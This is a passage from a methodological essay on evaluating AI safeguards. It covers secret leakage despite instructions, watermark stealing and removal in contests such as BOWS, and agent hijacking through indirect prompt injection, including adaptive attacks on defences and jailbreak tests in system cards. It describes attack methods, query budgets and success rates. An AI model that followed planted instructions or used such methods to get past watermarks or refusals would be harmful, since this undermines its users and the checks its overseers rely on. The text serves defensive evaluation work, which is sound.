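More forceful instructions sometimes made the leak worse. On Claude Opus 4.6, per-digit accuracy was no better than chance with a short instruction to keep the number secret, but rose to 64% with a long, emphatic policy. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked strongly regardless of the wording. A developer who strengthened such an instruction after a model failed a direct-request test could therefore increase a leak that the test does not detect.

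The experiment is a limited model of other safeguards. The adversary knew the secret's length and could study the same model beforehand, and random digits are much simpler than a page of hidden instructions. But the adversary saw only text, and one who could also see token probabilities might learn more.

### How many outputs reveal a text watermark's rule

Researchers studying text watermarks have mostly counted the outputs an adversary needs to infer the rule that decides which tokens the watermark favours, without estimating leakage in bits. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) approximated this rule for several watermarks from 30,000 replies, without access to the detector. The replies would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024.

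With the approximate rule, they could forge the main watermark they studied with an average success rate of over 80%. A forgery counted only if the text was of good quality and was flagged as watermarked by a detector set to wrongly flag one ordinary text in 1,000. Using the rule with a paraphrasing tool, they could also remove that watermark from long texts more than 80% of the time, while the tool alone almost never removed it. In a test with fewer replies, around 10,000 were enough for forgery to succeed nearly as often.

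One variant, whose rule depends on the sum of values computed from the three preceding tokens, had somewhat better key security and was harder to forge, with forgery success rates from 54% to 77%. But it was less robust. Ordinary paraphrasing removed its mark from 71% to 92% of texts, compared with at most 38% for the other watermarks in that test.

*Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026) also used 10,000 watermarked texts, which it describes as deliberately fewer than earlier methods required. The reduction is modest, since Jovanović and colleagues' results had already levelled off near that number. Both figures are upper limits on security because each comes from a single method.

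Counting the possible rules gives a much less useful figure. *A Semantic Invariant Robust Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) notes that a watermark based on the previous k tokens has as many rules as there are sequences of k tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and k = 3, that is about 33 trillion rules. Jovanović and colleagues collected at most 24 million tokens, yet they forged watermarks that used three previous tokens by approximating some of the rules. The 2023 paper calls the relationships between its own watermark's rules too complex to calculate and reports attack success rates instead.

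An earlier paper, *CATER* (2022), analyzes whether an adversary can identify a watermark's rules exactly. The watermark changes word choices depending on grammatical context, and the paper gives a lower bound on the number of contexts for which an adversary will have only a few examples. When the contexts are complex, many patterns unrelated to the watermark look like its rules. This makes the exact rules hard to identify, but the analysis doesn't rule out that an approximate version would help a forger.

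Detection time can also limit security. In the design from *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), keeping the watermark from distorting text over more queries makes detection slower. According to the paper, detection time therefore effectively caps the number of queries an adversary needs to learn about the key. The proofs for undetectable watermarks, by contrast, cover any feasible number of queries, under their own assumptions.

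### Safeguards with no published estimate

No estimates appear to have been published of how much information input and output filters leak per query about their decision rules or a hidden threshold. For refusal training, the available estimates concern success flags, so they do not measure what an adversary learns about the safeguard as a whole. An evaluator of either safeguard can report how many queries an attack needed and what the adversary could see, but has no published basis for converting the query count into bits of security.

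## Testing in stages as the adversary learns more

An evaluator who has no proof or leakage estimate for a safeguard can still have people or programs attack it. The result depends on what these testers know, how often they can query the safeguard and how long they keep trying. In staged testing, the evaluator starts with testers who know little and gradually gives them more information and access, such as the safeguard's design, additional outputs or unlimited use of a detector. If attacks begin to succeed after one of these additions, the safeguard probably depended on adversaries not having that information or access.

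Watermarking researchers at first tested watermarks with fixed sets of edits. The best watermarks did well on Stirmark, the standard set around 2000, but Voloshynovskiy, Pereira and colleagues (2001) objected in *Attack modelling* that Stirmark's tests did not properly model how watermarking works and so had little chance of removing the best marks. Public contests later brought in people who could study a watermark and change their approach as they learned.

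### Two stages of the first BOWS contest

ECRYPT, a European network of cryptology researchers, ran the first Break Our Watermarking System contest (BOWS) from 15 December 2005 to 15 June 2006. Entrants received three watermarked greyscale photographs and could upload altered versions to a website, which reported whether the watermark was still there. They had to remove the watermark from all three photographs without damaging them too much, which meant a typical change of no more than about 8 grey levels per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255.

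The organisers of the BOWS contest kept the watermarking method secret for the first three months. They then named the published algorithm they had used and left the contest open for another three months, without a prize. They also set a daily limit on detector queries from each internet address. According to *Lessons from the BOWS Contest* (Westfeld, 2006), the limit was 40 at first, rose to 5,000 in January and fell to 3,000 by the end of March.

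The watermark was very robust to generic disturbances. Westfeld, who took part in the contest, found that random noise removed it only when the noise's standard deviation reached 26 to 37 grey levels, which heavily degraded the pictures. The detector still found the mark after he dimmed the photographs to just over 1% of their brightness, leaving only four shades of grey. Nobody met the contest's conditions in the first six weeks.

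The table shows how much smaller the changes became once people studied the watermark. Its figures are the typical change per pixel (the square root of the average squared change), calculated from the published quality scores. Craver, Atakli and Yu won the first stage. Comesaña and Pérez-González worked outside the contest because one of them sat on its steering committee.

| Who removed the mark | What they used | Typical change (grey levels) |
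|---|---|---|
| Westfeld, with random noise | Nothing about the watermark | 26 to 37 |
| Craver, Atakli and Yu | A design they had partly worked out from the detector | 2.8 |
| Westfeld, second stage | The published algorithm and about 100,000 queries per image | 0.23 to 0.36 |
| Comesaña and Pérez-González | The published algorithm and the secret key | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Comesaña and Pérez-González | Only yes-or-no answers, but unlimited queries | 0.32 to 0.39 |

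Westfeld's final changes were roughly a hundred times smaller than the random noise that had the same effect. For image classifiers, Ford and colleagues calculated a similar gap between random and well-chosen changes.

The design did not stay secret for long in the first stage. In *How we broke the BOWS watermark*, Craver, Atakli and Yu (2007) describe working out how the watermark operated before seriously trying to remove it. In *Breaking the BOWS Watermarking System*, Comesaña and Pérez-González (2007) report that the detector's tolerance of severe damage helped them do the same. Craver's team called such tolerance "superrobustness" and considered it a security weakness. Another team, including Furon and Cayre, two of the researchers behind the leakage theory, said they had identified the algorithm through social engineering, meaning they got the information from people. An evaluator should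 therefore record what the testers found out during a stage as well as what they received at the start.

Westfeld concluded that the published algorithm mainly saved him from dead ends and that he could have reached the same quality without it, although he began his most successful attack nine days after the second stage opened. The number of queries mattered more. The three photographs required about 300,000 queries, or 100,000 per image. One address would need 20 years to make that many at the original limit of 40 a day, or 100 days at 3,000 a day.

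The algorithm did make another attack possible, a search for the secret key. Comesaña and Pérez-González ran the search on their own computer with a public version of the software and found the key after nine days. The key was number 7,168, so a search upwards from the lowest number reached it after about 7,000 keys, the equivalent of a 13-bit key. Broken Arrows, the watermark in the next contest, had a 128-bit seed.

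Finding the key did more damage than any other attack because it worked on every image marked with that key. With the other attacks, Westfeld would have had to repeat his work on each new image. Random disturbances could not have revealed how short the key was, but an evaluator could have found out by asking the developer.

Comesaña and Pérez-González then used the key to run the detector themselves, which freed them from the query limit. Their last result in the table therefore shows what an attacker can achieve with unlimited queries and without using the design, not how well the watermark would have survived under the contest's limits. The attack was also fragile. When a reviewer copied the altered photographs out of the paper's PDF, the detector found the mark again in two of the three. If an adversary needs the mark to stay undetected after reposting, the evaluator should also apply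 ordinary disturbances to the attacked images.

Westfeld removed the watermark by rotating the photographs by between a fifth and half of a degree, but the contest rejected the results because its quality measure compared images pixel by pixel. By that measure, shifting a photograph by a single pixel scored much worse than visibly distorting its sky. The scoring rule hid this weakness by giving entrants little reason to pursue small rotations, even though anyone could make them without studying the watermark.

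### Many images with one key

The second contest, BOWS-2, ran from 17 July 2007 to 17 April 2008, according to the IEEE Signal Processing Society. Its watermark, Broken Arrows, had already passed its designers' tests against ordinary image processing on 2,000 pictures, with a false-alarm rate below three in a million. The designers described the results in the paper *Broken Arrows* as "a promising and strong basis for the challenge".

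In the first episode, each address could query the detector only 30 times a day, and the watermark proved very robust. The organisers lifted this limit in the second episode so that entrants could analyse the detector's responses. *Fast Determination of Sensitivity in the Presence of Countermeasures in BOWS-2* (2009) notes that this kind of attack can learn up to one bit about the watermark from each query. Under the first episode's limit, an address could therefore have collected at most 30 bits a day. The paper also describes a way around the countermeasures built into Broken Arrows.

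During the second and third episodes, entrants could also study many pictures marked with the same key, and they found security flaws that were not found in the first. These findings agree with the simulations by Bas and Furon, in which the key length of simpler watermarks collapsed after a few observations. Their 128-bit figure for Broken Arrows assumed no observations, so the findings do not contradict it.

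The designers responded with a different embedding technique and settings that left a fainter trace, and these changes were enough to counter the published attacks. But those attacks had been chosen before the watermark was changed. Finding out whether the new version had weaknesses of its own would require another round of testing by people free to study it.

### Two tracks at the same time

Entrants in the later stages of both BOWS contests had more experience as well as more information, so the contests cannot show exactly how much the information helped. Erasing the Invisible (2024), a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, reduced this problem by running two tracks at once. Entrants in the black-box track received only watermarked images, while those in the beige-box track also received labels naming the watermarking method. The separation was incomplete because a team could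 enter both tracks.

In the contest, 298 teams made 2,722 submissions over about seven weeks, or roughly nine each, and received feedback along the way. *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”* (Ding et al., 2025) reports that the top five teams in both tracks removed the mark from at least 89% of images on average while keeping the quality high. Hiding the method therefore did not protect the watermarks from the best teams. Their results are more relevant to a security claim than the average across all teams, because a watermark owner can't choose who attacks.

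The organisers also guarded against the scoring problem in BOWS. Human judges chose the winners, so nobody could win by exploiting a flaw in the quality measure. Leading teams also had to submit their code for inspection. The rules prohibited exploiting loopholes such as a leak of the underlying model. This kept the contest fair, but a real adversary would use such a leak, so a developer needs a separate test to claim protection against such an adversary.

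### Hijacking an agent

Language-model agents read emails, files and web pages while they work. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in this material, hoping the agent will follow them instead of its user's. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then called the US AI Safety Institute, measured how much new attacks written for one particular model change an evaluation's results.

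Its staff tested agents built on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released three months earlier. They used AgentDojo, an open-source test in which agents do office work, book travel, use the messaging program Slack or handle banking. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used a random selection of the office tasks to write new attacks, which they tried on office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the testers had written them only for office tasks.

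Setting tasks aside makes the result easier to interpret, because an attack's success rate on the tasks used to develop it may be higher than its rate on other tasks. Once testers stop changing the attack and try it on a random sample of new tasks, an evaluator can calculate a confidence interval just as for random disturbances. The interval applies only to that attack. An adversary can always use that attack or look for a better one, so 81% is an estimate of the least that an adversary could achieve on such tasks.

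CAISI also examined how much an adversary gains from repeated attempts. Across five malicious tasks, the average attack success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attack had the same independent 57% chance of succeeding on each attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25. The agent must therefore have resisted some attacks far more consistently than others. An attack that failed all 25 times could still have a success rate of up to about 11% per attempt, by the usual 95% bound.

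The five tasks also ranged in seriousness, from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom. CAISI found that the agent often ran a malicious program but seldom stole files. The average of 57% hides this difference, so an evaluator should report each task's results separately.

The model is more than two years old, so these rates do not describe current agents, but newer agents can still be hijacked. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, published about a year later, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. Nasr and colleagues had reported in October 2025 that most of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection failed more than 90% of the time under adaptive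 testing.

Success rates in the contest still ranged from 8.5% of attempts for the weakest model to 0.5% for the strongest, which people hijacked 61 times in 11,969 attempts. These rates can't be compared with the 81% from CAISI's earlier test, because the contest counted every failed experiment, including those that taught contestants what to try next, while the earlier test counted only uses of a finished attack. Contest results are more informative when they report how many goals people achieved against each model and how much effort each goal took.

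### A comparison between different cases

Several studies now test the same defences with both fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing defences and RETA, a new one that trains an agent to check whether each action follows from the user's request. They used AgentDojo and two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The fixed attacks were ready-made templates, and the adaptive attacks were six automated methods that revise an injected instruction based on how the defended agent responds.

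For each defence, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate against the seven existing defences rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. The table gives the results for some of the defences on this model.

| Defence | Best fixed attack, 420 cases | Best adaptive attack, 40 cases |
|---|---|---|
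| None | 46.2% | 57.5% |
| Sandwiching (repeats trusted instructions around outside material) | 25.5% | 27.5% |
| PIGuard (a filter) | 5.7% | 50.0% |
| MELON (compares the agent's actions with those in a second, hidden run) | 6.0% | 30.0% |
| MetaSecAlign (trains the model to ignore injected instructions) | 4.5% | 25.0% |
| RETA | 3.3% | 7.5% |

The two columns cover different cases. Because adaptive attacks take a lot of computing, He and colleagues ran them on only 40 of the 420 cases. They chose these 40 because simple fixed attacks had already worked on them against the undefended model. Higher rates on these cases would be unsurprising even if the adaptive attacks were no better than the fixed ones.

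The PIGuard results show how much this could matter. The best adaptive attack succeeded in 20 of the 40 cases. If it had failed in all the other 380, its rate across the full set would have been 4.8%, slightly below the 5.7% for the best fixed attack. It would very likely have succeeded in some of them, but the published figures do not show how many. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would give a fair comparison and take little extra work.

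The undefended model provides a partial check because it had no defence for the adaptive attacks to work around. Its rate still rose by 11 percentage points, which must come from the choice of cases or from generally stronger attacks. The average rise for the seven defences was 20 points, so perhaps half of it has nothing to do with adapting to a defence. PIGuard's 44-point rise is much harder to explain this way. Sandwiching's two-point rise is no evidence that adaptive attacks did better against it.

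Some of the adaptive attacks were weak, even though the choice of cases makes them look stronger. On the undefended model, at least one simple fixed attack had worked in each of the 40 cases, but the six adaptive methods succeeded in only 17.5% to 57.5% of them. A real adversary would try the simple attacks first and keep using any that worked.

He and colleagues report that adaptive attacks against RETA on Qwen3-4B had an average success rate of 2.9%. The six attack methods succeeded in three, two, one, one, zero and zero of the 40 cases. An adversary who tried all six would succeed in three to seven cases (7.5% to 17.5%), depending on how much the successes overlap. With so few cases, even the most successful attack's rate of 7.5% has a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 20%. RETA still did better than the other defences on this model, but these results don't show that its failure rate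 is below 10%.

A low attack success rate can also mean that an agent has stopped doing its users' tasks. With PromptGuard, another filter in the study, two of the fixed attacks never succeeded on Qwen3-4B, but the agent completed fewer than 20% of its users' tasks, compared with 46% without a defence. He et al. therefore report completed user tasks alongside successful attacks.

Their experiments also show why developers should test again after a repair. In a pilot, they trained a model on examples from an automated adaptive attacker. The model became better at resisting the attacks it had seen, but the success rate of one unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Most of the attacker's examples used the same two templates, so the model learned to recognise those. RETA's training rewards the attacker for finding different strategies, which is meant to prevent this.

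### Query and time budgets

The attack budget should follow from the threat model. If an operator reliably limits each account to 100 queries and an adversary can open ten accounts, a test with 1,000 queries is enough for the operator's purposes. Nasr and colleagues argue against artificial limits on computing power, because a defence can easily look strong when its opponent has too little. Both approaches are reasonable, but only the second describes the safeguard itself, because a result from the first holds only while the operator's limits do.

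An evaluator can serve both purposes by reporting results at several budgets. Westfeld's work on one of the BOWS photographs is an example. He first removed the mark with a typical change of 1.9 grey levels. After about 2,500 more queries the change was down to 0.9, and by about 100,000 queries it was 0.23. The early result showed that he could remove the mark within the contest's limit. The extra queries made the damage almost invisible, which would matter to someone who wanted to sell the picture but not to someone who only wanted to post it.

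An adversary with a small query budget can still produce a usable attack. Comesaña and Pérez-González report that another BOWS entrant, John Earl, needed slightly more than 1,500 queries, though with a typical change of three to five grey levels. Even at the original limit of 40 a day, one person could make that many queries in under six weeks.

When attacks get different budgets, the evaluator can't tell whether the method or the budget caused a difference in results. In the study by He and colleagues, the search method that did best against RETA on Qwen3-4B had 200 queries per case, while two methods that train an attacking model had 80. Those two might have done better with more queries. Successful attacks on RETA took a median of 19 rounds of revision, compared with 11 for MetaSecAlign. This suggests that RETA takes more effort to defeat, but the median leaves out every attack that failed,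 and a round means something different for each method.

Besides queries, attackers need time to think. During the first six weeks of BOWS, entrants were learning how the detector behaved, and Westfeld's first success came only in February. An automated test can use up its queries in an afternoon, before anyone has time to notice a pattern.

### What the testers know

An evaluator can best measure how much a piece of information helps the adversary by adding it on its own. BOWS-2 lifted the query limit and let entrants study many marked images, so its result shows that the watermark was weak under the combined conditions but not how much each one contributed. Using a separate group of testers for each stage also helps, because people can't forget a design they saw earlier. But the groups may differ in skill, so each needs enough testers to keep one unusually good person from deciding the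 comparison.

The order of the stages can save work. An attack that succeeds without knowledge of the design also works for someone who has that knowledge, because they can ignore it, so the evaluator need not repeat the attack in later stages. A safeguard that resists well-informed testers also resists less-informed ones. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether a safeguard is secure can therefore start by giving testers full knowledge, and run the other stages only if the safeguard fails.

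### Human and automated testers

People still find attacks on language models that automated methods miss. Nasr and colleagues say that existing automated attacks are slow, expensive and need careful adjustment, and that experts routinely do better through trial and error. Methods that calculate small changes work well on images but remain unreliable on text, so Nasr and colleagues recommend automated methods that propose and revise whole prompts.

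Contests can collect human attempts on a large scale. Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran one from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Contestants tried to make 22 anonymous models carry out 44 kinds of harmful action. According to Gray Swan (2025), they made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded, for $171,800 in prizes. That is about ten cents per attempt, not counting the cost of running the contest. The organisers released the 44 goals in four waves, so contestants had new problems throughout the month.

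Automated methods are easier to repeat. A developer can run the same method with the same budget on each new version of a safeguard, which is impractical with 400 volunteers who have learned from the last round. In their tests, He and colleagues also removed the randomness from the models' replies, so anyone with the same model weights should get the same result. But this leaves out the chance that an attack that fails once will succeed on a later attempt, as happened in CAISI's test.

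Automated tests can reuse attacks that people discover. After the contest with 13 models, CAISI and its partners tried successful attacks on other models and found that those developed against the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. An evaluator with several models and few human testers can therefore assign those testers to the most robust model and try their successful attacks on the rest. This can find failures in the less robust models with little extra effort, but it doesn't replace testing them individually.

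Someone has to confirm that an attack really succeeded, whoever does the testing. Automated attackers may exploit errors in the scoring program instead of weaknesses in the safeguard, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

### When to stop

One confirmed success refutes the claim that nobody can defeat a safeguard, so the evaluator can stop there. Estimating how often the safeguard fails, or how much effort it takes to defeat, requires a longer test with a fixed end, such as a date or a number of queries. Testing until the first successful attack also measures effort, provided the evaluator records the runs that ended without one.

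In WhibOx, a white-box cryptography contest, entrants submit programs containing a hidden secret key, and anyone may take a program apart to look for the key. Each program earns more points the longer it stays unbroken. In the first edition, in 2017, no program lasted more than 28 days. Survival times are easier to compare than verdicts of "broken", although they also depend on how many people tried to break the program and how skilled they were.

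An evaluator should fix the stopping rule before the test begins. If BOWS had ended after six weeks, its organisers could truthfully have said that nobody had met the conditions, and the watermark would have looked much stronger than it was. A developer who can end a test at any time could create the same false impression by stopping when testers are finding little. Waiting until testers have found nothing new for a set period is a sensible minimum, but it can't guarantee that they have run out of ideas. In BOWS, the organisers raised the query limit during the first stage and published the algorithm after it, and much better attacks followed.

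### Why failed attacks are weaker evidence

A successful attack proves that the safeguard can fail under the conditions of the test, whatever the tester's skill and even if other testers' attacks fail. A failed attack shows only that this tester did not find a way through with this budget.

Even a large number of failed attacks does not show that a safeguard will withstand an adversary. A run of random trials with no failures limits how high the failure rate can be only because the trials are independent draws from the distribution the evaluator cares about. An adversary's attempts are neither independent nor a random sample of possible attacks. A thousand attempts based on the same mistaken idea about the safeguard may reveal little more than the first ten.

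The strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on how likely the testers were to find a weakness if there was one. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a safeguard has a serious weakness, and that the testers would find it half the time. If they find nothing, the chance that the weakness exists falls only to 33%. If they would have found it 90% of the time, the chance falls to 9%. More testing strengthens the evidence to the extent that it makes finding a weakness more likely, so a new approach or a tester with different experience may add more than another thousand similar queries.

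Nobody can measure this probability directly, but an evaluator can check whether an attack works by trying it where it should succeed. In He and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B, one adaptive method, RL-Hammer, succeeded in 1 of 40 cases against RETA, which looks like strong protection. But it succeeded in only 2 of 40 when the model had no defence, so its failure against RETA is almost no evidence that RETA works.

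## Judging a published safeguard evaluation

A reviewer usually can't rerun the tests behind a published evaluation and has to judge it from what the developer wrote. Five questions bring out most of what matters:

1. Which property did the evaluators measure: random-perturbation robustness, key security or adversarial robustness? Headings are a poor guide, because developers use "robustness" and "security" for different things.
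2. What did the testers know about the safeguard's design, training and rules?
3. What could they observe, and how many queries or outputs did they have?
4. Which attack or estimator produced the figure?
5. What does the result leave out, such as other layers of the product, other versions or other kinds of attack?

Even careful researchers can make the fourth answer easy to miss. The infinite security ratio of Secure Neural Watermarking is a result for one estimator, principal component analysis, but Gesny and Giboulot label the column in their results table only "η-Security". Anyone who copies the entry without the surrounding text implies that the result applies to every estimator.

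### What Google DeepMind measured

The SynthID-Image report of October 2025 contains results for SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, not the version that marks Google's own images. Gowal and colleagues marked 10,000 ImageNet photographs and applied 30 common transformations, including rotation, compression, added noise and overlaid text. They compared SynthID-O with seven other watermarking models, setting each detector to flag an average of one unmarked image in 1,000 under the strongest transformations.

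When the strength of each transformation was chosen at random, SynthID-O detected 99.98% of the marked images. The next best model, Meta's Watermark Anything, detected 90.62%. At the strongest settings, the figures were 99.72% and 83.37%. These are very good results for random-perturbation robustness, and they cover a wider range of edits than most watermarking papers use.

The label on the second set of figures could mislead a reader. Gowal and colleagues call the strongest settings "worst", but earlier in the report they use "worst-case" for an attacker who modifies an image specifically to fool the detector. The test that produced the 99.72% included no such attacker. The most severe setting may not even be the hardest one for a detector, since Gowal and colleagues point out that neural networks can be more vulnerable to small rotations than to quarter turns.

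The detection rate is also a poor guide to whether the payload, the 136-bit message in each mark, can be read correctly. Under the strongest combinations of transformations, SynthID-O still detected 98.06% of marks but read only 89.46% of the payload bits correctly, an average of about 14 wrong bits per image. The payload table gives accuracy per bit, without error correction, but not the share of images whose whole payload was read correctly. Someone who needs to know which customer generated an image would have to ask for that share, measured with whatever error correction the product uses.

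### Whether the report mixes up its properties

Gesny and Giboulot accuse the SynthID-Image report of conflating adversarial robustness and model extraction with "genuine watermarking security", in which they include forgery, removal and the extraction of secrets. They add that the report seems to treat adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs crafted to fool a model, as the main way to attack a watermark.

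The report's wording partly supports this. Gowal and colleagues group all these problems under security, but they also write that adversarial robustness is "an important but not the only part of security", so they recognise a difference. They list model extraction separately from forgery, as a further objective that helps an attacker remove or forge marks. This is reasonable, because someone with a copy of the detector can use it to practise crafted changes in private.

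The complaint about adversarial machine learning is better founded. Gowal and colleagues write that attackers' tools come largely from that field, and they describe three: crafted inputs, substitute models for developing them, and generative models that redraw an image and may remove its mark. None of these tools estimates a key from a collection of marked images, which is the attack that Cayre and colleagues built their theory around. But the report's defences address more than these three tools. Two of the defences are meant to stop people from comparing differently marked copies of an image or moving a mark from one image to another.

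Gesny and Giboulot's own list is loose in one respect, because forgery and removal are goals that an attacker can reach with either a stolen key or a crafted input. Sorting attacks by goal, as Gowal and colleagues do, is therefore not a mistake in itself, but it becomes a problem when a reviewer wants to know how hard each route is, since the two routes need different tests and repairs.

The report has a larger gap on that point than its critics describe. Neither its security section nor its results section gives a success rate, a number of queries or a number of marked images for any deliberate attack. Gowal and colleagues say they found relevant attacks by having people try to defeat the system, and added these attacks to their automated benchmarks. They also say they "ensured" robustness against weak models that redraw images, and that it was "sufficient" to enforce adversarial robustness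 only against attackers with limited information and computing power. A reviewer can't check either statement without knowing what the attacks achieved and what level of failure Google considered acceptable.

The report's abstract claims leading performance only for image quality and robustness to common perturbations, and the experiments support that claim. Citing the 99.72% as evidence that SynthID is secure would be a mistake.

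### What OpenAI measured

AI developers publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, describes the model as "significantly more robust than its predecessors". In the card's robustness section, the word means resistance to people trying to defeat the model. The SynthID-Image report uses the same word for resistance to everyday edits, so the two documents' robustness results measure different properties.

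OpenAI tested the main model without the additional safeguards it uses in production, and writes that the section "only measures one layer of robustness in our safety stack". Testing the model alone makes the results easier to interpret, because a filter can't hide a weakness in the refusal training. OpenAI adds that production safeguards such as classifiers make jailbreaks much more difficult, but it doesn't measure the difference in this section.

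The first jailbreak test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. Attacking models, including one called GPT-Red, wrote the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI reports the share of prompts each model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. Half of the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra could not have done well on those by learning that attacker's patterns.

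This test shows whether old attacks still work on a new model. It favours the new model in any comparison with earlier ones, and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models are expected to score lower on prompts designed to defeat them. In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If OpenAI built that set the same way, some of the 32.5-point gap reflects the choice of prompts. An adversary's chance of success could also be higher than the 8.5% of requests Astra didn't refuse, because an adversary who found out which prompts worked would use only those.

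The second test comes much closer to measuring adversarial security. The attackers converse with the model and change their strategy in response to its answers, and they were quite different from the attackers used in training. For a budget of n attempts, OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, and plots this success rate against n. Readers can look up the result for the budget in their own threat model, which a single average would not allow.

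OpenAI does not state how many turns each attempt in this test may have, what the attackers knew about Astra's training or rules, or whether people took part alongside automated attackers. It explains that more harmful answers receive worse scores, but not where it draws the line between safe and unsafe answers. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says that Astra can refuse more cautiously when an account has been flagged as high-risk, but it does not specify in the jailbreak section which setting the attackers faced.

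How much the model reasons before it answers could also change the result. In its August update for GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it runs safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting available to users, because most use happens there, and capability evaluations at the highest. The lowest setting may be a demanding test of refusals, since OpenAI says reasoning helps its models resist attempts to bypass the rules. But an adversary can choose a higher setting, where a successful jailbreak might produce more capable help. The text of Astra's jailbreak section does not give the reasoning setting.

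OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injection attacks, up from 96.23% before. The failure rate therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. This figure is an average over queries, whereas the multiturn jailbreak test requires the model to resist every attempt. If each attack had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an adversary would have a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000. If the failures came from a few situations in which the model always fails, an adversary who found one of them would need only one attempt.

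OpenAI used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra against prompt injection and GPT-Red's automated evaluations to test it. OpenAI says that some attackers in the jailbreak tests were held out of training, but it doesn't say this about the internal injection tests. A high score on the injection tests could therefore partly reflect Astra's familiarity with GPT-Red. OpenAI also had Astra tested with Gray Swan's tools, which is a useful check on this problem.

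The table applies the reviewer's questions to the main tests in both documents.

| Question | SynthID-O, detection tests | GPT-6 Astra, jailbreak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Random-perturbation robustness | Adversarial robustness of the refusal training |
| Testers' knowledge | Not relevant, because nobody adapted the edits to the detector | Not stated |
| Observations | None | Earlier models' replies for the fixed prompts; Astra's replies, over a set number of attempts, for the multiturn test |
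| Source of the figure | 30 common transformations | Prompts written to defeat earlier models, and attackers that adapt during a conversation |
| Left out | Key estimation, crafted changes, recovery of the whole payload | Production filters, and disturbances unrelated to the safeguard |

Neither document reports on the security of hidden keys. Refusal training has no key, but a reviewer of SynthID could reasonably ask how many watermarked images an attacker would need to estimate the hidden keys that Gowal and colleagues mention.

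### How EU law divides the properties

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, treats the two kinds of failure separately for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. One paragraph requires these systems to be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Another, on cybersecurity, requires them to be resilient to unauthorised people who try to exploit their vulnerabilities, and it specifically mentions inputs designed to make a model err. Tests that use only random noise provide evidence that a system meets the first requirement, but very little evidence that it meets the second.

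Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-detectable form. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The article does not define "robust" or mention security, and it does not distinguish between surviving random changes and resisting deliberate attacks. A provider could argue that a mark complies if it survives compression and cropping, as SynthID-O does. A critic could answer that a mark is not reliable if anyone with the right tool can remove it. The feasibility condition gives the provider some leeway, because no known watermark resists every attack.

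The Act's codes of practice are voluntary documents that help companies show compliance. A reviewer needs to check which code a company means. Gesny and Giboulot write that the Act and its code have made marking mandatory, but the code in their references is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The code on marking and labelling AI-generated content is a separate document. If a developer cites compliance with the marking code as evidence of security, the reviewer should check whether the version it followed includes tests of deliberate removal and forgery, and then ask for the results. A statement of compliance isn't enough, because a mark may meet a robustness requirement by surviving ordinary edits alone.

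### When the model or its safeguards change

A test result describes one version of a safeguard in one configuration. For example, SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). The variants shared an underlying model but had different safeguards. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, GPT-6 Astra had refused requests for help in evading biological screening, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused them.

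SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the same test. The failure shows that a new model may not refuse everything its predecessor refused. Testing only the complete product would not have revealed the change, because every variant with production safeguards refused every request. The updated variant's perfect score is good evidence that OpenAI fixed the reported failure, but weaker evidence about other requests, because a repair can be specific to the cases that prompted it.

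A reviewer should also check that a favourable result comes from the released configuration and not from one that the developer later replaced. SecureBio received access on 26 October, reported its preliminary findings four days later and received the updated configurations on 6 November. It delivered its final report on 13 November, so it had a week with the configurations closest to the ones OpenAI released.

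Safeguards can also change after release without a new model name. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and revised it two days later to reflect a change in how its safeguards around AI development behaved. A citation of the card therefore needs the version date as well as the title. OpenAI likewise corrected some of Astra's health results in September after finding a misconfigured test.

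Keeping the same safeguards when a model is updated does not guarantee that earlier test results still hold. OpenAI said that it had implemented the same set of safeguards for the August update to GPT-5.6 as before. After such an update, a filter may well be identical, but it may have to handle different outputs. Refusal training is part of the model, so changing the model can change what it refuses. An evaluator has to repeat the tests of the refusal training and at least a sample of the tests of the whole product.

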